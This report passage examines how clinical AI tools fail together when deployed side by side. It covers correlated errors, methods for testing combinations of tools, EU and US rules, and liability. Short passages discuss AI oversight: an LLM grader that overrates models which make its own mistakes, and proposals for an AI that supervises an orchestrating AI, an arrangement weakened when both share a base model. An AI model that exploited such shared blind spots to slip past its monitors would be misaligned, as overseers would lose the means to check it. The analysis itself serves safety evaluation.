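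They then tested whether shared components raise this ratio. Training models on the same data reliably raised it on three datasets used in fairness research. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Keeping the base model fixed and training only a simple final layer produced more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. Two products with the same base model may therefore fail less similarly than their common origin suggests.

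*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial systems fail on the same inputs. It compared three companies' systems on each of three tasks (recognizing spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text), using 11 datasets. In one speech dataset, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In all 11 datasets, shared failures were more common than they would be if errors were independent.

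Improving one system did little for the people whom all three failed. Amazon's sentiment tool became more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. It correctly classified 78 texts that all three tools had previously gotten wrong, but began to misclassify 78 others that the other two also got wrong, so these changes did not reduce the number of texts that all three misclassified. Across all such updates, cases that every system had gotten wrong made up 27% of the possible improvements but only about 10% of the actual ones.

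Hard cases probably explain part of this pattern. For them to explain all of it, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. All three systems also failed on some images of faces that people found easy to label. The companies disclose too little about their systems to show whether shared data or components explain the rest.

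The study also had two AI models and two dermatologists judge whether 656 skin lesions were malignant. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone, but overall their errors overlapped even more than the models' did, so a second doctor is not necessarily a more independent check than a second model.

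### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they measure something different from the correlation in the clot example.

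Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A hospital that buys the two most accurate products might therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate.

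Researchers disagree about how harmful such agreement is in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that competing employers can be worse off if they all adopt the same algorithm, even a more accurate one. Other work cited by Kim and colleagues finds that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from and about as many people are hired. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm raises the risk that a person is excluded everywhere. These favorable arguments apply poorly to diagnosis, because an applicant rejected by every employer leaves a job for someone else, whereas no other patient benefits when every detector misses a clot.

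Shared errors also weaken AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The hospital platform with seven agents in a row also has a critic agent that reviews discharge summaries. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* reports that the critic reduced the rate of summaries needing substantial correction by 42%. But a critic with the same blind spots as the agent that writes the summaries would tend to miss that agent's most persistent errors.

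Telling the critic to take a different view may not be enough. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at making the same choice, but much worse at making different choices from each other.

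## How a combination of models can be tested

A hospital could test its tools together to look for shared errors, crowded queues and neglected alerts, but it can't test every combination. Fifty tools make 1,225 pairs and 2^50 possible subsets, or about 10^15. Testing every subset at one per second would take more than 35 million years. Randomized trials become unwieldy with far fewer combinations. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) notes that a trial of every combination of six treatments has 64 groups, which may be too many to report separately.

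The objection rules out exhaustive testing, but a hospital can be selective, because most tools can affect each other only through something they share.

### A map of what the tools share

The table describes an invented ward with six tools.

| Tool | Main inputs | Who acts on the output | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Vital signs, lab results | Nurse | Antibiotics, fluids |
| Deterioration alert | Vital signs, lab results | Nurse, rapid-response team | Team visits, transfers |
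| Drug alerts | Prescriptions | Doctor | Prescriptions |
| Note-writing tool | Conversations | Doctor | Patients' notes |
| Readmission score | Notes, past admissions | Discharge coordinator | Follow-up visits |
| CT triage device | Chest CTs | Radiologist | Reading order |

Six tools make 15 pairs, but only four pairs here have a direct link:

- The sepsis and deterioration alerts use the same measurements and interrupt the same nurse.
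- Sepsis alerts lead to antibiotic orders, which can set off drug alerts.
- The doctor who answers the drug alerts also corrects the draft notes.
- The readmission score reads those notes.

The hospital can start with these four. If each of 50 tools had direct links to four others, the hospital would have 100 pairs to examine instead of 1,225, and a 51st tool might add only four more.

Effects can also travel along a chain. An extra sepsis alert might lead to an antibiotic order, which triggers a drug alert, which leaves the doctor less time to correct the note used to calculate the readmission score. Testing models only in pairs assumes that such chains matter less than direct links. That is plausible because staff can interrupt the chain at each step, but three tools that page the same nurse probably need to be tested together.

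The CT device has no link to the other five tools. However, the radiologist's list may also include scans from the emergency department, where another device flags strokes, so the map has to include shared people and queues beyond the ward. Links through patients' records need separate treatment because any tool that changes outcomes also changes the data others may later learn from, which would connect nearly every pair. The hospital could check those links whenever a maker retrains a model.

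Such a map is only a proposal so far. It could miss links that vendors don't disclose, such as a base model shared by two products.

### Six methods and what they can detect

The table lists six ways to test linked tools, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The last column covers only published work, and hospitals may have run other tests privately.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Use on combinations |
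|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ways the workflow could fail | How often it fails | Radiotherapy system from several vendors |
| Joint replay | Overlapping alerts, shared errors | Staff responses | Rival or successive models |
| Joint silent mode | The same on live data, plus delays and missing inputs | Staff responses | Single tools only |
| Simulation | Effects under assumed staff responses | Whether the assumptions are right | Triage queues, intensive-care models |
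| Staged introduction | Effect of adding one tool to the others | The tool's effect without the others | Single tools only |
| Factorial trial | The interaction itself | Small interactions, unless the trial is very large | Two colonoscopy tools |

### Hazard analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when every component works. A team first decides which harms it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each action, the team asks what would happen if someone omitted it, did it wrongly or at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. On the invented ward, for example, the nurse might delay calling the rapid-response team because a sepsis alert for the same patient requires antibiotics first.

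*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) applied STPA to a service at Massachusetts General Hospital that connects software from several vendors and adjusts each radiation treatment to a scan taken during the session. The team identified 119 control actions and 496 ways they could become unsafe. Existing checks would catch 257 of these, but 95 would probably go unnoticed. Many involved moving information between systems by hand. For instance, a therapist might forget to copy patient-positioning instructions from one company's record system to another's treatment system.

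The analysis took a modest amount of staff time. Seven people met for an hour a month over a year and did several hours of work between meetings. But the service started treating patients during the study, so the team couldn't measure whether its safeguards reduced errors. Analysts can also miss problems. Foote and colleagues cite a group that used a related method on the same kind of treatment machine and found after a year that some of its fears did not apply and that it had missed several failures.

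*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes six studies that used STPA, and *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to clinicians working with a diagnostic AI. A hospital could apply the same steps to several prediction models, and the diagram would also help it draw the map of links.

### Replay on past records

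In a joint replay, the hospital runs several models on the same stored cases and compares their outputs patient by patient. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems the same 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed on 11 cases (34%, 95% confidence interval 20% to 52%), and there was only one case on which none failed. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Testing one system alone would have revealed its miss, but not that the other six would also miss the fracture.

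The replay should keep more than the final answers. In one *ClinEdge* case, all seven systems chose the correct option, but three had misread the image.

A replay can also measure how much two tools' alerts overlap. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) compared the patients whom different models marked as high-risk. The overlap was 46.6% for two mammogram models that predicted the same endpoint and 2.5% for two that predicted different endpoints. For models that read heart tracings, the figures were 49.6% and 14.2%. On this evidence, a second tool for the same condition would produce many duplicate alerts, while a tool for a different condition would mostly flag other patients.

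For the invented ward, the hospital could run the sepsis and deterioration models on last year's records. If the sepsis model raised 300 alerts and the deterioration model raised 400, and these included 60 pairs in which both models flagged the same patient within an hour, merging each pair into one alert would reduce interruptions from 700 to 640. The note-writing tool would be harder to test this way, because the hospital may not have kept recordings of the conversations.

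### Why silent mode misses staff responses

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that silent mode uses live data to test whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make a model impractical. Running the models together in this mode can also show whether one model receives another's output in time to use it.

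Silent mode can't measure how two models interact to affect patients' outcomes. If both models run silently, staff give the same care whatever the models predict. Apart from chance, the number of deaths is then the same with both models, either one or neither, so the measured interaction is zero even for a pair that would do serious harm in use.

To run all its tools silently, the hospital would have to hide alerts that its staff already rely on. In practice, it would run only the new model silently and record when that model's alerts would have arrived among the visible ones. From this record, the hospital could learn that a nurse would have received five alerts in ten minutes, but not which of them the nurse would have ignored.

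*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run of this kind for one tool in England's health service. Radiologists didn't see the tool's output, so they couldn't rely on it too much during the run, but the run also couldn't show whether they would in normal use. *High Time for Pathology AI* also notes that a silent run can't directly establish that a tool reduces workload.

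*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing a model at each site before use and repeating the test regularly, because patients, equipment and ways of working change. The proposal covers one model at a time. In a combined system, a change to any linked tool would be another reason to repeat the test.

### Simulation and staged introduction

A simulation can include staff responses only as assumptions. Multi-QuCAD does this for triage queues, and Vaid and colleagues did it for intensive-care models. The hospital can vary the assumptions to see how badly staff would have to respond before a new tool did harm. Suppose a sepsis alert saves five patients per 1,000 and a new deterioration alert would save another two. The new alert does more harm than good only if it reduces the benefit of the sepsis alert by more than 40%. A pilot would then only need to rule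 out a drop that large, which is easier than measuring the exact effect.

In a staged introduction, the hospital turns on the new tool in a few wards at a time. This compares care under the existing tools with care under the existing tools plus the new one, which is the comparison a buyer most needs. It doesn't show what the new tool would do on its own, so a poor result could mean that the tools interfere with each other or that the new one doesn't work. If the hospital compares one ward before and after the change, the effect of a flu season could also look like an effect of the tool. Choosing the order of the wards at random and comparing wards with and without the new tool in the same weeks reduces that risk.

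### The price of a factorial trial

A 2 by 2 factorial trial randomizes patients to neither tool, only the first, only the second, or both, and so supplies all four numbers in the interaction formula. Its drawback is that it needs many patients, and *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows why. Suppose N patients are divided equally among the four groups, and σ is the standard deviation of their individual results.

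1. Each group has N/4 patients, so its average has a variance of 4σ²/N.
2. The main effect of a tool compares the half of the patients who have it with the half who don't. Each half's average has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the variance of the difference is 4σ²/N.
3. The interaction adds or subtracts all four group averages, so its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N.
4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 2σ/√N for the main effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction.

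The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the main effect itself. Detecting an interaction half that large takes 16 times as many. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives an example with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, where detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 people in total, an interaction of 0.3 takes 2,656, and an interaction of 0.15 takes 10,624.

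Severe interference is therefore the easiest to detect. If one tool works only when the other is off, the interaction is twice that tool's average effect (its main effect), and a trial large enough to detect the main effect is also large enough to detect the interaction. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

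A trial that measures deaths needs many patients to detect even a large interaction. In the earlier example, two tools together caused seven more deaths per 1,000 patients than their separate results predicted. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 28,000 patients in each of four groups, or 113,000 in all. A trial that measures time to treatment would need far fewer, but faster treatment doesn't always save lives.

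Kahan and colleagues warn that a factorial trial can test two treatments efficiently or study how they interact, but generally not both. If researchers assume that the treatments don't interact, they can test both with roughly as many participants as they would need to test one. Studying the interaction takes more participants, and many trials that set out to do so are too small to detect it.

### A factorial trial of two AI tools

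In *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) randomized 1,076 colonoscopy patients in this way at a hospital in Wuhan. One tool drew a box around possible polyps. The other showed how fast the doctor was withdrawing the instrument, because polyps are easier to miss at high speed. They wanted to know whether the two tools would complement each other or overload the doctor with information. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

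| Tools in use | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.76% |
| Polyp detector | 21.27% |
| Speed monitor | 24.54% |
| Both | 30.60% |

The interaction is 30.60 − 21.27 − 24.54 + 14.76 = −0.45 percentage points, so the combined benefit was almost exactly the sum of the separate benefits. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +9.5 points. The tools' average effects were only 6.3 and 9.6 points, so the trial can't rule out that the tools substantially weaken or strengthen each other's effects.

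Yao and colleagues found that doctors detected more adenomas with both the speed monitor and the polyp detector than with the detector alone. They concluded that the monitor significantly improved the detector's efficacy, but the monitor helped about as much without the detector, so the result isn't evidence that it made the detector itself work better. One system also presented both displays, whereas hospitals often combine products that their makers didn't design to be used together.

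A cheaper trial compares using all the models together with using none. This shows whether the combination helps, but not which part is responsible. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* found that when two drugs share the benefit fairly evenly, detecting both contributions can take eight times as many patients as detecting the combined benefit.

A trial that leaves out one of the four groups has a similar problem. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a dementia trial in which 12.4% of the comparison group received a new diagnosis, compared with 10.3% of the group given a machine-learning marker and 15.4% of the group given the marker plus a patient questionnaire. No group was given the questionnaire alone, so the trial can't show whether the marker added anything to it.

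### Randomizing by ward

When a trial randomizes individual patients, the same nurse may care for patients in different arms, which can hide competition for the nurse's attention. This may have happened in Wilson and colleagues' trial of a kidney alert. Randomizing wards instead keeps each nurse mostly within one arm. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* notes that factorial trials can randomize clusters such as wards.

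This adds to the cost because patients on one ward tend to have similar results, so each extra patient supplies less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and r is the correlation between patients on the same ward. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 3. The trial of 2,656 people would need about 7,900 people, or 40 wards. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about 160 wards, so the trial would need a group of hospitals.

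Wards are not always the right unit to randomize, because one rapid-response team may serve all of them or one radiologist may read all their scans. In that case, the hospital could change the tools from week to week in random order, although staff habits from one week might carry over into the next. The trial should randomize whatever unit contains the shared person or queue, which the map of links can help identify.

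### When a maker updates a model

A maker may update a model soon after such a trial ends. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what the old trial can still establish if it randomized groups of staff, such as hospitals, to different models or to none.

1. If the new version gives a patient the same output as a version in the trial, the trial's results for similar patients are relevant.
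2. Staff may trust a more accurate version more. Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same output, higher accuracy never makes outcomes worse. A less accurate version in the trial then gives a lower limit on survival, and a more accurate one gives an upper limit.
3. If no version in the trial gave that output for such patients, their survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A version that raises the alert threshold is therefore easier to assess than one that lowers it, because lowering it creates alerts for patients who got none in the trial. If these patients are 3% of the total, the range for survival is at least three percentage points wide, or 30 deaths per 1,000 patients, which is far larger than any effect in the earlier example.

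In a simulation of 5,000 patients, the more accurate of two model updates led to lower survival. It correctly predicted disease 62.5% of the time and led to 48% survival, while the other was right 47.5% of the time and led to 71% survival. The more accurate model alerted staff to the sickest patients, for whom an alert did little good.

The method doesn't directly cover combinations. It assumes that a model's output and accuracy capture its whole effect on patients, so adding a second alerting tool after the trial could make the results irrelevant even if the first model never changes.

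One of its checks could still help detect interference. Chen and Oberst assume that a patient who triggers no alert gets the same care as if there were no model. To test this, researchers can compare outcomes between hospitals with and without the model for patients who wouldn't trigger an alert. If these patients do worse where the model is running, that would suggest that alerts about other patients are taking attention away from them. Chen and Oberst also recommend including several models in the original trial, which lets researchers assess more updates later.

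### Tests after the tools go live

An exposure log records which version of each model ran on which patient, what staff saw and what they did next. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) explains that public reports of harm from AI devices don't reliably show how many patients the devices served. Ten incidents among 1,000 patients exposed to two alerts would be far more worrying than ten among 100,000. The log also lets a hospital compare patients exposed to one tool with those exposed to both, though sicker patients usually trigger more tools.

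Some of the logging needed to test a combination of models is already practical. *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools* followed staff use of three AI tools at two Romanian cancer centres and recorded the software versions. Testing combinations would also require a record of each patient's exposure to the tools.

Held-out groups make the comparison fairer. Suppose a hospital treats 20,000 patients a year and randomly withholds each of two tools from 10% of them, independently. Then 16,200 patients have both tools, 1,800 have only the first, 1,800 have only the second and 200 have neither. This is a permanent factorial trial, but because only 200 patients have neither tool, it measures the interaction about as precisely as a balanced trial of 2,600 patients. To measure effects on attention, the hospital would have to hold out wards instead of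 patients, which would reduce the precision further.

If the first tool prevents five deaths per 1,000 patients, withholding it from 2,000 patients a year would lead to about ten more deaths. But in the earlier example, patients with only the second tool did better than those with both, and the kidney alert that Wilson and colleagues tested may have done harm at two hospitals. Withholding a tool is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps alongside the others. It becomes hard to justify once good evidence shows a benefit, so the hospital should decide in advance when to stop withholding it.

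Whichever groups it compares, the hospital needs to measure outcomes for the whole ward, including patients whom no tool flagged.

A limit on total alerts is more a safeguard than a test. A ward might allow 12 alerts per nurse per shift and add a new tool only if its alerts fit within that limit or replaced less useful ones. The right limit is unknown, and a strict one could suppress a necessary warning. The hospital could try different limits on different wards and compare how quickly staff treat all their patients.

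Trial removal tests a tool that is already part of the system. The hospital turns it off on randomly chosen wards and measures what happens there. In the earlier example, removing the first tool from a hospital with both would lower deaths from 46 to 44 per 1,000. The first few weeks could be misleading, because staff who have come to depend on an alert may need time to resume their own checks. Sebin and Sebin list planned studies of switching tools off as a research priority.

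### Tracing one failure through the ward

Sebin and Sebin propose following a failure through five stages, with a check at each. Although they wrote it for single AI systems, a failure that involves two alerts could follow the same path:

1. **Upstream vulnerability:** A faulty sensor records a fast pulse. The hospital monitors its data for errors and unexplained shifts.
2. **AI behaviour:** The sepsis and deterioration models both give false alarms. The hospital tracks each model's local performance.
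3. **Human response:** The nurse takes the second alert as confirmation of the first. The hospital measures overrides, the burden of alerts and how often staff follow bad advice.
4. **Effect on care:** The patient moves to the last intensive-care bed. The hospital monitors treatment, waiting times and capacity.
5. **Harm:** Another patient waits too long for a bed. The hospital records harm and near misses per exposure.

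Each check has an accountable person or team, a review schedule and a condition that triggers action, such as changing a threshold or suspending the model.

Two studies that Sebin and Sebin cite illustrate why it helps to separate the stages. At 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers judged that a language model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final record. But a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. A hospital that counted only bad outputs would have overestimated the harm to patients, though a 14-day trial could miss later effects.

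No one has yet tested the full proposal prospectively, and it leaves each hospital to set its own limits for errors, alerts and delays. Its incident report form has fields for the product, version and staff response, among others. Adding a field for the other tools active at the time would make the form much more useful for finding interactions.

### Replacing many tools with one model

A hospital could instead replace many narrow tools with one broad model. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) tested four general models on 86 tasks from 14 clinical domains. These models give a probability for each possible answer in a single pass, and one request can contain all the questions about a case. So one model could, in principle, estimate a patient's risks of sepsis, deterioration and readmission together.

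This would remove some interactions between products. The hospital could use one definition of sepsis and combine related alerts into a single message. Unannounced changes to the vocabulary of one company's scribe would no longer affect another company's risk score. However, it might slightly reduce accuracy. In Bedi and colleagues' study of four abdominal diseases, the best team of specialized agents diagnosed slightly more cases correctly than the best single agent.

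These interactions depend more on the ward than on how many companies supply it. Even with a single supplier, the nurse would have limited time, the radiologist would read one scan at a time, and treatment prompted by the model would change the records on which its maker retrains it.

Other interactions would still occur, but inside the product. If the model misreads one measurement, its sepsis and deterioration estimates could both be wrong, and there would be no separate tool to give a different result. An update that improves one task might make another worse. Eighty-six tasks also make 3,655 pairs, so exhaustive testing is a problem here too. The maker can do some of this testing more easily than a hospital can, because it has the whole model before any hospital buys it. It could ask the model the questions separately and then together, and rerun every task after each update. It would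 still need to test the model on a real ward to find out what staff do with the answers.

*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* proposes running separate models on one shared platform as a middle course. It argues that isolated tools make hospitals duplicate their data work, validation and security reviews. A platform could also hold the exposure log and enforce the limit on alerts, and the hospital could still turn off one model without losing the rest.

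## Who is responsible for the combination under present rules

Current rules rarely specify who is responsible for testing a combination. European and US rules cover some combinations, mainly those that a company designs or sells as a unit. The table shows whether each rule applies when a hospital buys two independent products, such as a sepsis alert and a deterioration alert, and runs them on the same ward.

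| Rule | When it applies | Two independent products on one ward |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 22 | Someone combines devices to sell them as a system or pack | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | A company sells, or an organization uses, a high-risk AI system | Partly covered |
| FDA guidance on products with several functions | One product has a device function and other functions | Not covered |
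| FDA guidance on interoperable devices | A device exchanges data with another product | Covered only if they exchange data |
| FDA guidance on decision support | A maker needs to know whether its software is a device | Not covered |

### European rules

EU law defines a system as a combination of products "intended to be interconnected or combined" for a specific medical purpose (Norwegian Medical Products Agency, *Systems and procedure packs of medical devices*). Article 22 applies to anyone who combines CE-marked devices "in order to place them on the market" (Medical Device HQ, *MDR article 22 systems and procedure packs*). Article 22 doesn't apply to a hospital that buys two alerts for its own wards, because the hospital isn't selling anything.

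A company that sold the two alerts as one package would have to declare that it had checked their compatibility in line with the makers' instructions. The package would get no CE mark of its own, and the company would have lighter duties than a manufacturer, according to MedDeviceGuide's *EU MDR Article 22*. Its duties grow if one product lacks a CE mark or the combination doesn't fit the products' original purposes, because the law then treats the package as a new device that needs its own assessment. A compatibility check could still easily miss the risk that nurses neglect alerts, because the instructions for a sepsis alert are unlikely to state how many other alerts a nurse can handle.

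The regulation also requires software makers to reduce the risk of harmful interactions between their software and its IT environment. That environment could include other models, but a maker can't test its product against a set of tools that differs between hospitals.

The AI Act comes closest to covering independent products. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The provider, usually the maker, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. Under Article 72, this monitoring must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The deployer, here the hospital, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell the provider about problems.

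So the providers of the sepsis and deterioration tools might each have to study how the other's tool affects their own. But neither would necessarily have the other's logs, and the Act doesn't require the hospital to assess the two together. These duties also don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed many of the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for many stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to technical standards and assessment systems that aren't ready. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed changing the list of product laws through which the Act applies to medical devices, so the duties could change again.

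### US guidance

FDA's 2020 guidance on products with several functions would cover an app that calculates insulin doses and keeps a food diary. The agency reviews the dose calculator, which is a device function, but not the diary. It expects the maker to assess whether the diary could make the calculator less safe or less effective. A hospital would want the same assessment for its two alerts, but the guidance applies only to functions within one product.

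The agency's 2017 guidance on interoperable devices covers products that exchange information through an electronic interface. It recommends that makers state what the interface is for, test it, consider foreseeable misuse and describe its limits in the labelling. These steps could help with a risk score that takes data directly from another company's device. The guidance does not cover two alerts that page the same nurse but exchange no data.

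FDA's decision-support guidance sorts software into devices and non-devices one function at a time, so it does not address combinations. It also leaves some hospital tools outside the agency's authority. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) notes that no national policy or governance structure guides the development and adoption of non-device AI. A regulator would therefore need new powers as well as new methods to assess every tool on a ward.

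### A pump and an oxygen monitor

Engineers have already worked out how to assure some combinations of bedside devices. A patient recovering from surgery may have a pump that delivers an opioid painkiller at the press of a button, and too much of the drug can slow breathing dangerously. The same patient may wear a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen. If the two devices aren't connected, a low reading sets off an alarm, but the pump can keep delivering the drug until someone arrives.

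ASTM F2761, a 2009 standard, describes an "integrated clinical environment" for connecting such devices. The devices send data over a network to a supervisor, a computer that runs a program for one clinical purpose, and a data logger records what happens. Suppose a hospital wants the supervisor to stop the pump when the patient's oxygen falls. With invented figures, the specification could look like this:

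1. Clinicians decide that the pump must stop within 60 seconds of the patient's oxygen saturation falling below 90%.
2. The oximeter's maker guarantees that the reading lags behind the patient's actual level by at most 20 seconds.
3. The supervisor checks the reading every five seconds. If the reading is recent and at least 90%, the supervisor gives the pump permission to run for another 15 seconds.
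4. The pump's maker guarantees that the pump stops within two seconds of its permission running out.

In the worst case, the reading stays at 90% or above for 20 seconds after the patient's oxygen falls, and the supervisor renews the permission at the last moment. The pump then stops after 20 + 15 + 2 = 37 seconds. It also stops if the network fails, because no new permission arrives. If the supervisor sent a stop command instead, the pump would keep running whenever that command got lost.

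Composition works in this example because the 60-second limit follows from what each maker guarantees about its own part. The hospital could therefore replace the oximeter with any model whose lag is at most 43 seconds. Engineers would still need to test the assembled devices and check the clinical assumptions. For example, a patient receiving extra oxygen can have a normal reading for some time after their breathing slows, and a clip that slips off the finger could interrupt pain relief for no reason.

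The method applies only partly to AI alerts. A hospital could require a nurse to respond to every correct sepsis alert within ten minutes, but nobody can guarantee a nurse's response time the way a maker guarantees a pump's. The method is more promising where one tool passes data to another. The maker of a note-writing tool could guarantee which sections each note contains and give notice before changing them, and the maker of a risk score could state which sections it needs.

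In the pump example, someone also decided to join the devices and wrote down what the pair had to do. IEC 80001-1, a standard first published in 2010 for medical devices on IT networks, gives that responsibility to the hospital. Under the standard, the hospital is the "responsible organization" and should assess risks to safety, effectiveness and security before connecting a device or changing the network. Hospitals, makers and IT suppliers can set out who does what in a written responsibility agreement.

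The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it covers connections, not staff attention. But similar reasoning applies to attention. Two devices that each work well could delay each other's alarms if they overload the same network, and only the hospital knows what else is connected. The hospital could assess a nurse's alert load in the same way before turning on a new model.

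### Five kinds of AI in intensive care

*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) divides AI tools into five "paradigms" by how many tasks they do and how many patients and devices they handle.

| Paradigm | Example | Approved products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One patient, narrow task | Predicts low blood pressure | Yes |
| 2. Several patients, narrow task | Ranks patients by risk of deterioration | Yes |
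| 3. One patient, broad tasks | Suggests diagnoses and next tests | None |
| 4. Several patients, broad tasks | Flags problems and proposes tasks across the unit | None |
| 5. Orchestrating AI | Activates other tools, alerts staff and starts tests | None |

They argue that device rules suit the first two paradigms well and could cover the third and fourth with some changes. They think only the fifth needs regulation as a "system-of-systems". In the fifth, an orchestrating AI would act with some autonomy to coordinate devices and non-device products, and could change how it combined them. A regulator would find it hard to define the boundaries of such a product. Article 22 offers only a partial solution because it assumes a fixed combination.

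Freyer and colleagues would keep separate approvals for the subsystems but also consider how an update to one affects the whole. They suggest regulators could require an independent AI to supervise the orchestrator, with audit trails and a way for people to override it. That safeguard would be weaker if the supervising AI and the orchestrator shared a base model.

This division makes sense for deciding which products a regulator can certify, but it is less convincing as a guide to which intensive care units need testing as a whole. Even when no tool coordinates the others, a nurse can miss an alert or a scan can move down a queue. Freyer and colleagues recognize that tools in the second paradigm affect several patients at once, but treat this mainly as an ethical question of fairness.

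Their own list of 26 intensive-care products shows that tools in the first two paradigms could easily be used together. Two of the products predict sepsis, two predict kidney injury, and at least four warn of low blood pressure or instability. One patient could easily trigger a sepsis alert, an instability alert and a kidney alert, although a hospital is unlikely to buy two tools for the same purpose and some are not sold in both Europe and the United States. The list also includes aiOS, a platform that integrates several AI tools to coordinate care, so the distinction between separate products and an orchestrated system may already be unclear.

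In one respect, uncoordinated tools are harder to regulate than an orchestrator. A regulator can demand evidence about the whole system from the orchestrator's maker, but when five companies' products are merely used on the same ward, no company has made the combination, so there is no maker to demand that evidence from.

### Liability when each product works as specified

Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert after a night of false deterioration alerts, and the patient dies. The sepsis tool fired when it should have, and the deterioration tool produced no more false alarms than its specification allowed. Most of the alerts the nurse dismissed that night were wrong. The hospital bought two approved products and followed their instructions.

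Freyer and colleagues describe two main branches of liability. Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for its product. Under fault-based liability, a clinician, hospital or manufacturer is liable for breaching a duty of care if the breach caused the injury. In this example, the family might struggle to show that either product was defective or that anyone was at fault. Their best argument may be that the hospital should have foreseen the effect of the combined alerts, because only the hospital knew about both tools. A court might be more receptive if hospitals routinely checked their total alert load, because a hospital that skipped the check would then fall below normal practice.

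A hospital can also take on a maker's duties. Freyer and colleagues explain that an organization can become the provider under the AI Act if it rebrands a high-risk system, changes its intended purpose or significantly modifies it. A hospital that wrote its own software to merge the two alerts and make the combination safer might therefore increase its legal exposure.

Each added company makes a lawsuit harder. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and may have contracts that shift liability between them. Contracts can also affect the outcome when only one tool is involved. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in an Alabama case over a death, the developer of heart-screening software escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

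The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to change how this responsibility is divided. Its late October 2026 brief gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one party cover another's losses.

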